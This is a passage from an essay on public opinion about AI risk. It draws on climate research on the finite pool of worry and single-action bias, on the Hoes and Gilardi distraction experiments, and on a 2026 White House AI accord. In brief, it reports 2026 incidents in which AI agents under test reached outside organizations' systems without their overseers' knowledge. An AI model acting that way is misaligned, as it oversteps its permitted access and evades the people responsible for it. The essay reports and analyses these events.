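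They reduced this problem by adjusting for attitudes such as trust in science and the belief that Silicon Valley should be free to innovate. These attitudes may not capture everything that leads people to use AI. For example, the published estimates do not include age as a factor, and young men were especially likely to use chatbots regularly. Adjusting could also remove part of a real effect, if using ChatGPT makes people less worried by making them more willing to let companies innovate freely.

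Palm and colleagues surveyed each person only once. A panel study, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly, could show whether their concern fell after they started using a chatbot. It still couldn't show that using the chatbot caused the fall, because people might start using one after a friend persuades them that it is safe. An experiment that gave free subscriptions to half of a group of non-users would be more convincing. Such studies are worth doing because, in the climate research, the link between experience and concern largely disappeared when researchers followed opinion over time.

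National trends suggest that any reassuring effect of using chatbots is not very strong. In Pew's polls, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 15 points between 2021, the year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026. If the effect were strong, concern should have fallen as the tools spread, unless something else raised it by more. Frightening news and fear for jobs might have done that.

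### The 2026 incidents as warnings

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents under test had reached the systems of outside organizations. These incidents resemble an AI catastrophe much more than a chat with a chatbot does, because the agents did something harmful without the knowledge of the people responsible for them. One might expect the incidents to have served as a warning, if anything short of a disaster could.

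To see whether they did, we need answers to the same question from before and after. Since March 2026, Reuters/Ipsos has asked Americans whether AI is having a negative impact on society. In the poll that ended on September 20, 39 percent thought it was, up from 36 percent in August and the highest share so far, according to The Straits Times. If the August poll had about as many respondents as the September one (1,277), this 3-point rise has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so it could be chance.

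The timing is also wrong for measuring the incidents' effect. The first disclosures came in July, so the August poll would already include any immediate reaction to them. By late September, people had also heard about the Anthropic researcher's resignation and the AI companies' calls for a slowdown. A person who thinks AI is bad for society may also be thinking of jobs or data centers.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports answers to a more relevant question, whether people are concerned that AI will end humanity. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent. Too much else happened in those three years for the increase among liberals to be attributed to the incidents. Conservatives were no more concerned after the incidents than in 2023, so the incidents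 did not raise their concern much, unless it had fallen beforehand.

People may have interpreted the same news differently, as they do extreme weather. Some could see an early case of AI escaping human control, and others an ordinary security failure at a careless company. Only the first interpretation gives people a reason to worry more about catastrophe. A survey could ask people which interpretation they accept, but it would have the same problem as the research on attribution, because people who already feared AI would tend to choose the first. The news may also have reassured people who noticed mainly that the damage was limited, since they could count the incidents as further evidence that things turn out fine.

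Many people may also have heard little about what happened. Engagious reported that its account of the Hugging Face incident was persuasive, which would be surprising if everyone had already heard the story and drawn the same conclusion.

Any increase in concern could be temporary. The effect of a warm spell on climate opinion soon fades, and the students who sampled outcomes gave the most weight to their latest draws. A poll taken in the weeks after an incident might therefore exaggerate its lasting effect. Pew asked its question about concern and excitement in June 2026, just before the first disclosures. Asking it again in June 2027 would show whether concern was higher a year later, but not whether the incidents caused any increase.

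## Whether worries compete for limited room

In 2006 Weber warned that making people more worried about global warming might make them less worried about other risks. If she was right, a war or a rise in gas prices could lower worry about AI, and a successful campaign about human extinction from AI could lower worry about deepfakes, unemployment or the climate. The best tests of this idea came from two research teams that happened to have surveyed people about climate change before COVID-19 spread, and could question many of them again during the pandemic.

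### From bad news to Argentine farmers

Linville and Fischer (1991) studied people's preferences about the timing of emotional events. Someone who has just lost a job, for example, might prefer to get other bad news next week instead of today. Linville and Fischer proposed that people cope with such events using a limited supply of emotional resources that renews over time, which would explain why people generally like to spread the events out.

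Weber made a similar claim about risks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, trace it to her 1997 book chapter and say it was originally meant to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls.

The first climate evidence came from a farmers' association in the Argentine Pampas. The farmers rated how much they worried about politics, the economy, and weather and climate, according to Grist (2010). They then saw a climate forecast for the following spring. Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004) report in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* that the farmers afterwards saw climate as a greater risk and were less concerned about political uncertainty. The researchers took this as a sign of a finite pool of worry.

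Comparing the same people before and after is the right way to look for competition between worries. But a farmer who has just spent an hour on rainfall may be thinking less about politics when answering the second questionnaire, which would be a change in attention rather than worry. The project was also a pilot, meant partly to try out methods for a larger one. Although the farmers' concerns shifted, learning that a La Niña was likely had little effect on which crops they chose.

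### What a finite pool predicts

In its strictest form, the hypothesis is that a person's worries always add up to the same total. If someone's worry about a pandemic rises by four points, that same person's other worries must fall by four points in total.

A looser version sets only a maximum on how much a person can worry. Someone with few worries could take on a new one without giving up any others, and worries would compete only once the pool was full. This version is more plausible but harder to test, because nobody knows how to measure how full a person's pool is.

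The hypothesis has two main rivals. One is the finite pool of attention, in which a new threat draws people's attention away from old ones without reducing their worry about them. The other is affect generalization, in which fear of one threat spreads to others. A person who has seen a pandemic empty the supermarket shelves may find other disasters easier to imagine. The table shows what each predicts about climate change when a pandemic begins.

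| Hypothesis | Attention to climate change | Worry about climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Finite pool of worry | probably falls | falls |
| Finite pool of attention | falls | stays the same |
| Affect generalization | could go either way | rises |

Some apparent evidence that worries compete comes from the way pollsters ask their questions. Grist described a study from around 2010 in which Californians were less likely to call the environment the most important policy issue when unemployment rose in their county. But each person could name only one issue, so if more people named the economy, fewer could name anything else, even if nobody had become less worried about the environment. The same study found that people searched Google less for global warming when unemployment rose, but searches measure attention rather than worry. To test the finite pool of worry, researchers have to let people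 rate each worry separately.

### The same people before and during COVID-19

Evensen and colleagues surveyed 2,777 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019, chosen to match the population on age, sex, region, education, voting and several other characteristics. In June 2020, about three months into lockdown, 1,858 of them answered the same questions again. The pandemic had closed schools and shops by then, so it should have used up people's capacity for worry if any event could.

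Respondents' views on climate change hardly changed. Of four questions about its seriousness, only the one about "you and your family" showed a significant change, a fall of 0.10 on a five-point scale (d = 0.09). Respondents became slightly more convinced on four of five questions about whether climate change is real and caused by humans, though these changes were even smaller. When Evensen and colleagues asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19. For the United Kingdom, the two were almost level, at 42 and 43 percent.

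However, a person can worry less about climate change while still judging it to be just as serious. Evensen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later studies use more emotional measures. Events in the 14 months between the surveys, including large climate protests and the Australian wildfires, might also have raised concern about climate change while the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues doubt this because the pandemic affected people much more directly. Only 3 percent of the sample reported that they or a family member had taken part in the school strikes for the climate.

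A finite pool of worry could also produce changes this small if the loss were spread across many worries. Suppose that worry about disease rose by 2 points on a five-point scale and that 20 other worries shared the loss equally. Each would fall by 0.10, the size of the only decline that Evensen and colleagues found, so their survey can't rule out a finite pool. But a pool that works this way would hardly matter to a climate campaigner, because even a pandemic would barely reduce worry about any one issue.

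*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) offers the most direct comparison of worry with attention. Weber was a co-author, so the study was partly a test of her own hypothesis. The researchers used surveys, tweets and news articles to measure attention to several threats, and worry about them, in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

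An earlier conference poster by the same team, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), draws on about 20,000 survey responses, 15,000 of them from people questioned repeatedly between December 2019 and August 2020, as well as 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person's worry about COVID-19 increased, their worry about climate change tended to increase too. People also tended to worry more about terrorism, which has little to do with a virus, when case counts were higher. The perceived similarity between the pandemic and climate change explained only part of the link between those two worries.

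When online attention to COVID-19 rose, so did attention to unemployment and the economy, presumably because lockdowns were putting people out of work. A new threat may therefore draw attention to related subjects, even if it crowds out unrelated ones.

### Fewer tweets and calmer ones

Social media posts show what people choose to discuss unprompted. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, examined tweets that mentioned climate change. People posted about 8 million in 2019, 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). The number fell even though Twitter had more users in 2021 than in 2019 and there were more hurricanes and wildfires to discuss.

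Climate tweets also varied with the pandemic from day to day, with about 40 fewer for each additional 1,000 new COVID-19 cases in the United States that day, Dunaief reports in *D. None of the Above*. On a day with 100,000 new cases, that would be about 4,000 fewer, compared with an average of about 22,000 a day in 2019. The researchers controlled for media coverage, natural disasters and political events. Smirnov told Dunaief that even he, who studies climate change, was mostly worried in April 2020 about where his family would find food.

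Other data show the same loss of attention. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) reports that the sharing of Facebook links about climate change in the United States fell by 80 percent as COVID-19 spread in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn during record wildfires. Evensen and colleagues found that the proportion of British tweets containing "climate" fell from 0.145 to 0.064 percent, although opinions in their British panel had barely changed.

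None of this contradicts the surveys, because the number of posts measures attention rather than worry. But Smirnov and Hsieh also found that the remaining climate tweets became less fearful and angry when COVID-19 cases rose, and they interpreted this as a fall in worry. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) later found the same pattern in nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years. This weakening would fit Linville and Fischer's idea of a supply that renews, but people may also just have gotten used to the pandemic.

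The calmer tone could have appeared without anyone becoming less worried, because different people may have been tweeting about climate change. Suppose that in an ordinary week 60 worried people and 40 calm people each post once about the climate, so 60 percent of the posts express worry. When cases surge, half of the worried people post about COVID-19 instead, though they are still just as worried about the climate. That leaves 30 worried posts and 40 calm ones, so the worried share falls to 43 percent.

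Surveys have a different weakness because asking about a risk brings it to mind. Leaf Van Boven, a psychologist at the University of Colorado Boulder, and his colleagues found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, can make it seem more frightening and more worth preventing (CU Boulder, 2020). A person who hadn't thought about the climate for weeks might therefore report as much worry as before when surveyed about it.

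The surveys and the tweets could both be accurate. People may be as worried as ever when someone raises the subject but worry about it less often. How often they worry probably matters more for whether they act, since someone who worries about climate change only when a pollster asks is unlikely to join a campaign about it.

### Anxious people and hidden competition

Many studies ask each person once and find that those who worry more about one threat also worry more about another. This pattern can appear even if worries compete within each person, because some people are more anxious than others about almost everything.

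The table shows two imaginary people's worries, each rated from 0 to 10, before and during a pandemic. The anxious person's worries always add up to 12 and the calm person's to 4, so each person has a strictly finite pool of worry.

| Person and time | Worry about disease | Worry about climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious, before | 3 | 9 |
| Anxious, during | 7 | 5 |
| Calm, before | 1 | 3 |
| Calm, during | 3 | 1 |

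Two people may each become less worried about climate change as the pandemic makes them more worried about disease, while one remains more worried than the other about both. A survey taken only during the pandemic would then show a positive correlation between the two worries. A researcher would also need to have surveyed them beforehand to detect the competition.

The repeated surveys that Sisco and colleagues used avoid this problem, because they compare people with their earlier selves. Even so, they can't show that fear of COVID-19 made people more afraid of climate change. A month of bad sleep or bad news could have raised both worries. But the strict version of the hypothesis is hard to defend if worries about disease, the climate and terrorism can all rise together, since some other worry would have to fall enough to offset all three. The looser version could still be true, because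 most people's pools might not have been full.

### Recession and war

The earlier evidence for competition came mainly from the recession that began in 2008. Separate studies by Weber and Lorraine Whitmarsh concluded that economic worries had displaced concern about climate change, partly by making people more doubtful that it was real or serious. Evensen and colleagues suggest that the results differed in 2020 because climate change had by then become a "permanent member" of many people's worries. Opinions generally become more stable as people get to know a subject. If Evensen and colleagues are right, worry about AI may be easier to displace than worry about climate change, because most people have been thinking about AI for only a few years.

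The 2026 rise in gas prices provides a rough check on whether worries compete. Worry about gas and energy costs rose steeply between January and October, but Americans' opinion of AI in the Reuters/Ipsos polls was no better in September than in the spring. The price rise evidently did not make people less negative about AI, though they might have become more negative without it. The figures also come from different polls of different people, so they can't show how any one person's worries changed.

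War should be a harder test than a recession. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reports a phone survey of 2,014 adults in government-controlled Ukraine, conducted in September and October 2023, about 19 months after Russia's full-scale invasion. Interviewers asked people how much the war had affected their lives, from 0 to 10, and how worried they were about experiencing bad weather linked to climate change within three years.

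| Effect of the war on the person's life | People | Highly worried about climate-related weather |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 444 | 44% |
| 6 to 9 | 518 | 40% |
| 10 ("my life changed completely") | 1,052 | 56% |

After adjusting for age, sex and region, Błaszczyk and Dyczek found that the odds of high rather than low worry about climate change were 2.35 times as great in the group worst affected by war as in the least-affected group. If war crowded out this worry, the odds would be lower in the worst-affected group. The researchers think severe trauma may make people more alert to other dangers.

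This is still a comparison between people, so it has the weakness shown in the imaginary example. An anxious person might say both that the war had completely changed their life and that they were very afraid of storms, and nobody had asked these people the same questions before the war. Some people also tend to choose the strongest answer to any question. That could explain why people who answered 10 were more worried than those the war had affected least, while people who answered 6 to 9 were not.

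Other studies of war disagree. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a large European experiment in which mentioning Russian aggression or COVID-19 reduced support for climate policy, compared with mentioning only the climate. They also cite a German experiment in which the war did not reduce people's willingness to support climate action. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review of research on young people, mentions evidence that worry about climate change falls during armed conflict, but calls the evidence for a finite pool mixed. Lower support for climate policy also doesn't necessarily mean less worry. A government at war has less money, so someone could want it to spend less on the climate while fearing warming just as much.

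### The distraction argument

The debate about competing worries in AI has mostly been about two groups of harms from the same technology. In 2023, after leading researchers and executives called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, critics complained that such talk distracted from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, disinformation and surveillance. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned against letting them distract policymakers.

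Richards and colleagues gave one of the fuller versions of the argument in their *Noema* essay. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and money spent on one problem cannot go to another. Attention is also limited, and because people take cues from one another about what to focus on, a whole society can end up focused on the same few subjects. They conclude that making extinction from AI a global priority would take resources and attention away from AI's present harms, and probably also from problems outside AI, including climate change, pandemics and nuclear war.

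They do not want all research on extinction to stop. They expect some of it, such as work on detecting AI systems that manipulate people, to be useful right away. They also accept that talk of rogue AI has drawn attention to AI safety. But they think researchers can do this research, and raise money for it, without appealing to fear of extinction.

Others reply that the two worries support each other. A person who hears that AI might escape human control may become more suspicious of all AI, including the software that screens their job application. Some measures, such as outside audits of AI models, could also address both groups of harms. On this view, if attention to extinction displaces anything, it might be subjects unrelated to AI. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of AI hype, once found the distraction argument convincing but later said publicly that he had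 been wrong.

Both arguments are plausible, and each depends on a testable claim. Affect generalization predicts that stories about extinction will also increase people's worry about present harms, while the finite pool of worry predicts that they will reduce it.

### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited participants online and balanced the samples for political ideology and gender. Nobody could take part more than once.

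- Study 1: 3,000 Americans, on February 1, 2024
- Study 2: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, on May 21, 2024
- Study 3: 4,800 Americans, on June 13, 2024

In each study, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. The fourth read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across topics.

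Participants then rated AI's threat to humanity, its present harms and its benefits. In Study 1, they rated capability, defined as how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question combined several things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In Study 3, they measured capability, likelihood and impact.

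The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. Each P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted upward because the researchers tested many hypotheses. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
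| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | -0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of destroying humanity, so readers had evidently taken them in. If the distraction argument were right about individual opinion, their ratings of present harms should have fallen. Of the seven ratings in the table, six rose and one fell.

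Only the Study 1 increase was significant after adjustment, so there is at most weak evidence that the two worries support each other. The best evidence for distraction is the one fall, in the perceived impact of present harms in Study 2, which came very close to significance but did not reappear in Study 3. Judging from the unadjusted P values, the estimates from Studies 2 and 3 were about equally precise, so it is reasonable to average them. This gives a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.2, which is compatible with no effect or a small distraction effect, but not a large one.

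Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. Participants did rate present harms as more likely, and AI as more capable of causing them. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because extinction would be far worse. They may have read "significant" loosely, or have had little room left at the top of the scale. Someone can also think extinction is less likely than biased software and still worry about it more. None of the ratings in the table measured worry as a feeling, so the experiments test the finite pool of worry only indirectly.

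### What a few headlines cannot show

Participants read the extinction headlines in addition to whatever else they had read that day, so they didn't miss any stories about bias. But newspaper space is limited. If an editor has room for ten articles about AI a week and gives five of them to extinction, readers see fewer about biased software. The experiments didn't test this tradeoff, so the results can't show what years of such coverage would do.

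Hoes and Gilardi also measured individual opinions, whereas much of Richards and colleagues' argument is about institutions. A foundation with $10 million to give away has a finite pool, whatever its staff worry about, and so does a legislative committee with time for six hearings. Public attention can also shift a lot while people's reported worry stays the same, as happened during the pandemic. In the University of Zurich article *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

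Governments' actions in 2023 are mixed evidence on whether concern about extreme AI risks crowds out other concerns. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, privacy and the effect on workers as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. The AI Safety Summit in Britain a few days later focused on the most advanced models and their extreme risks, and its organizers argued that other international bodies were already dealing with problems such as bias. Neither case shows what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

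The experiments also do not show whether talk of present harms distracts people from extinction risk. One group read headlines about present harms, but the article's analysis of distraction covers only the effects of the extinction headlines. The effect could differ in the two directions. For example, someone who thinks of AI risk as biased hiring software might regard the problem as solved once a law deals with such software.

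### AI and climate change

There is little direct evidence on whether worry about AI displaces worry about climate change, or the reverse. In their first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked people how important they considered other societal issues. The answers could have shown whether fear of AI lowers concern about anything else, but the article doesn't discuss them.

Existing polls can hide competition between worries or falsely suggest it. In Pew's election survey, Democratic voters gave both AI and climate change a higher priority than Republican voters did. This is another correlation between people, so it could hide competition within each person. The 2024 survey gave British adults three blank spaces for likely causes of extinction, so anyone who wrote "climate change" had one fewer space for AI. A low figure for AI in that survey doesn't show that worry about the climate had reduced worry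 about AI.

AI and climate change may also be too closely connected to compete as COVID-19 and terrorism did. Data centers use a lot of electricity, so a dispute over a new one can bring up both AI and emissions. Attention to the pandemic similarly increased attention to unemployment because those subjects were also connected. If people connect AI with climate change mainly through data centers, news about electricity use might raise attention to both, while news about rogue AI agents might raise attention only to AI.

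A panel survey could test this by asking the same people every month how worried they are about each threat and how often they have thought about it in the past week. If worry is finite, people would worry less about the climate after a major AI incident. If only attention is finite, they would think about the climate less often but worry about it just as much. The incidents of July 2026 would have been a good opportunity for this test if a team had run its first survey by June.

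## Whether one small response replaces larger ones

Weber also warned about single-action bias. If one step against a risk is enough to relieve people's worry, even a frightened public might do too little. Someone worried about AI might sign a petition and feel better, or voters might hear that AI companies have promised to act responsibly and stop asking for a law. The original evidence for the bias is thin. Later climate research suggests that small steps rarely discourage larger ones, with some important exceptions when people compare policies.

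### Farmers who took one precaution

Weber's early work on the subject was about how farmers adapt to climate change. In her chapter *Perception and expectation of climate change* (1998, though other papers date it to 1997), she argued that the effects of climate change on agriculture depend partly on what farmers perceive and do. Hansen and colleagues later looked for single-action bias among the same Argentine farmers in whom they saw signs of a finite pool of worry.

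Hansen and colleagues first gave 14 farmers a planning exercise about two imaginary farms. The farmers planned a season using only past climate records, then planned it again after seeing a forecast of a dry spring. Each time, they rated how much attention they would give to four kinds of decision, such as which crops to plant and how to sell them. If they had a single-action bias, farmers who gave more attention to one kind of decision should have given less to the others. The researchers found no such pattern. They suggested this was because the farmers rated all the decisions at once and did not carry any of them out, so no protective step had relieved their worry.

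The evidence for the bias came from what the farmers did on their real farms. Those who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (r = -0.52) and less likely to have ever signed up for crop insurance (r = -0.47). Hansen and colleagues treated grain storage, irrigation and crop insurance as protection against climate risk.

The irrigation result depends on very few people. Between 15 and 27 people answered the questionnaires, and only 8 percent irrigated, which is about two farmers. If 17 of 23 farmers had storage and the two who irrigated did not, r would be -0.52, as reported. If one of those two did have storage, r would be only -0.17.

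Many of the farmers had also taken more than one precaution. Storage was available to 74 percent, and 83 percent used crop insurance. If the same farmers answered both questions, at least 57 percent had both.

Even a reliable negative correlation would not show that relief made farmers stop taking further measures. A farmer who irrigates is less likely to lose a crop to drought, and so has less reason to insure it. A farmer who has just paid for a grain silo may have no money left for pumps. Farmers with higher incomes were more likely to buy insurance. Either farmer could still be as worried as before. To test whether relief was the cause, the researchers would have needed to measure worry before and after a real purchase and check whether the farmers who felt most relieved were the ones who stopped.

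### Three reasons to stop

Psychologists have proposed several ways in which a first step could lead to negative spillover. Three of them are easy to confuse:

- relieved worry: the danger feels less frightening once a person has done something about it
- moral licensing: a good deed seems to excuse a later lapse, as when someone who cycles to work all week feels entitled to a weekend flight
- sufficient progress: a person believes that enough has been done, whether or not they were ever worried

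Single-action bias, in Weber's sense, covers only cases where people do less because a first action relieved their worry. Moral licensing requires people to have done a good deed themselves, so it can't easily explain why a company's promise would make voters less interested in a law. Anyone's action can lead people to believe that enough progress has been made, and accurate information about how little the action achieved should correct that belief. The same information would have less effect on someone who feels they have earned a lapse.

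The same behavior can fit more than one of these explanations. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationships between pro-environmental behaviours* (Ciocîrlan, Baird and Rowe, 2025) cites a 2013 study in which a campaign to reduce water use led to higher energy use. Residents might have felt entitled to use more electricity, or thought they had done enough for the environment. In another study it cites, encouraging hotel guests to reuse towels also led them to turn off more lights, an example of positive spillover.

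### From one green behavior to another

*Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined studies in which an intervention encouraged one environmental behavior and researchers then measured the effect on something else.

| What the researchers measured afterwards | Average d |
|---|---|
| Intention to do something else for the environment | 0.17 |
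| Actually doing something else | -0.03 |
| Support for environmental policy | -0.01 |

People became somewhat more willing to take another step but did not take more steps. The 63-country climate experiment also improved what people said more than what they did. The two negative effects are tiny. At a d of -0.03, about 49 percent of the people encouraged to take a first step would do more afterwards than the average person who was not encouraged.

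An average near zero can hide positive spillover in some situations and negative in others. Maki and colleagues found that positive spillover was most likely when the two behaviors were similar and when the intervention appealed to people's intrinsic motivation, such as caring about the environment for its own sake. *More Green Than Gray?*, a preregistered update, combined 63 effect sizes from 38 studies of 26,613 people, but the evidence about the average effect was still weak.

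Ciocîrlan and colleagues asked whether people who do one thing for the environment also do others. Across 1,888 correlations from 26 studies, the average was r = 0.16 (95 percent interval 0.08 to 0.24). Different ways of saving energy were more strongly correlated with each other (r = 0.24) than with civic action (r = 0.11).

If most people stopped after one step, these correlations should be negative. But, like the correlations between worries, they compare different people. A committed environmentalist who would have done ten things might do only six after installing solar panels, and still do more than a neighbor who does two. Many of the studies also relied on self-reports, which could inflate the correlations if some people exaggerate everything they do.

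### A nudge instead of a tax

Negative spillover is easier to find when people think about policies. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on whether offering a nudge, a policy that steers people without restricting their choices, reduces support for a carbon tax. Their nudge signed households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out.

In the first experiment, 70 percent of participants would have introduced the tax when it was the only option. When the options were the tax, the nudge, both or neither, 55 percent chose the tax, alone or with the nudge. Across all the environmental experiments, the effect was d = 0.30 (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.37), many times the average effect on policy support in the Maki meta-analysis.

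Reluctance to adopt two policies does not by itself explain why the green nudge reduced support for the tax. In a later experiment that emphasized the tax's cost, offering the green nudge reduced support from 45 to 26 percent, but offering a nudge toward saving for retirement left it at about 44 percent. Considering the tax first also did not reduce support for the green nudge, as it should have if people stopped after any first step.

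A better explanation is that people thought the nudge would make enough progress. In the first experiment, participants thought the nudge and the tax would be about equally effective, although the tax would cut emissions far more. In the last experiment, 60 percent supported the tax after considering the nudge, but 72 percent supported it in another group that the researchers told how little the nudge would achieve. Support also rose, to 73 percent, when people read that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes, so wanting to avoid an expensive policy probably contributed too.

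People who knew about policy showed the effect too. Among alumni of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held a job that influenced policy, 76 percent supported the tax when they considered it first and 59 percent when they considered the nudge first.

Things people do at home may have a similar effect. The political scientist Seth Werfel found that saving energy at home could reduce support for national measures such as higher carbon taxes, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*. His paper, *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), also attributes this to a belief that enough progress has been made. For *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022), researchers surveyed 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand, some of whom first read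 about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste. Reading this lowered support for climate policy in agriculture and was less likely to lower support for biodiversity policy, according to Landcare Research.

But *Moderating spillover* reports that thinking about one's own sustainable behavior rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support dropped only under certain conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals rather than industry. That would help explain why the carbon tax was so vulnerable.

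### Petitions and privacy settings

The climate results give little reason to think that signing a petition would make someone do less about AI catastrophe. Signing a petition for AI regulation and writing to a senator are similar acts with the same goal, and Maki and colleagues found positive spillover most likely between similar acts. The direct costs of most AI safety rules would also fall on companies. Support for a rule that made chatbots expensive or took away a tool people used at work might be easier to crowd out.

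It is less clear whether changing a privacy setting would replace larger responses. Someone who stops a company from training its AI models on their conversations may feel relieved about their data but remain just as worried about losing control of AI, which is a different danger. But if they think of "AI risk" as one problem, changing the setting could make them feel that they have handled it. The weak positive correlation between saving energy and civic action suggests that private precautions and political ones can go together, though saving energy is only distantly comparable to changing a privacy setting.

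Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, advises campaigners to present small acts as steps toward a higher goal. AI campaigners could describe signing a petition as a first step toward a law and tell signers what to do next, instead of thanking them for keeping AI safe.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on what it calls "super intelligence." According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company agreed to:

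- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess it
- give an independent committee of its board oversight of the whole arrangement

Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it is not legally enforceable. It does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

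The accord could reduce pressure for a law much as the nudge reduced support for the tax. It deals with the same problem a law would, costs the public nothing, and might sound more effective than it is. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it should give people more confidence that AI will work as intended, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If voters who gained that confidence stopped asking for binding rules, it would be because they believed enough progress had been made, and perhaps also because they felt relieved.

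The accord could also make a law easier to pass. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which Congress could later adopt. A company that already pays an outside auditor has less reason to oppose a law that would force its competitors to hire one.

Single-action bias describes a government's decision poorly, because a government doesn't have a single store of worry that a pledge can reduce. Trump had supported rapid AI development all along and may have accepted a voluntary accord because he preferred it to regulation. If so, he intended the accord to replace a law, and better information about the accord's weaknesses would not have changed his mind.

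An accord could be worth having even if it makes a law less likely. As an invented example, suppose a law would prevent 10 units of harm and the accord alone would prevent 1. The accord adds nothing if the law passes. If the law has a 40 percent chance of passing without the accord, it prevents 4 units on average. With the accord, the average is still 4 if the law's chance falls to one in three (10 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3). The accord therefore does more harm than good only if it lowers the law's chance by more than about 7 percentage points. But if companies ignore the accord, any reduction in the law's chance is a loss.

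### Support for binding rules after the accord

Polls show no sign that the accord satisfied the public. A six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5 found that 80 percent of Democratic voters and 61 percent of Republican voters supported stricter government regulation of AI, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Fifty-seven percent of voters thought the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough, and 62 percent thought AI could get out of control and endanger humanity, about the same share as in August 2025.

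Other polls from around that time also found strong support for AI rules. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll published on October 2, 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), published a day earlier, reports that a vast majority favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66 percent wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025.

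Support was already high before the accord. In July, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described strong backing in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test. But none of these pollsters asked the same question just before and just after September 29. The rise that Navigator Research found covers ten months, during which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. The accord could have lowered support by several points while those break-ins raised it by more.

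Many voters may not have heard of the accord within a week, and others may have known that it was voluntary. Congress's failure to pass a law that week is also weak evidence, because Congress had not agreed on one before the accord and CNA reported that lawmakers would probably be away until after the midterm elections.

### How to test a pledge

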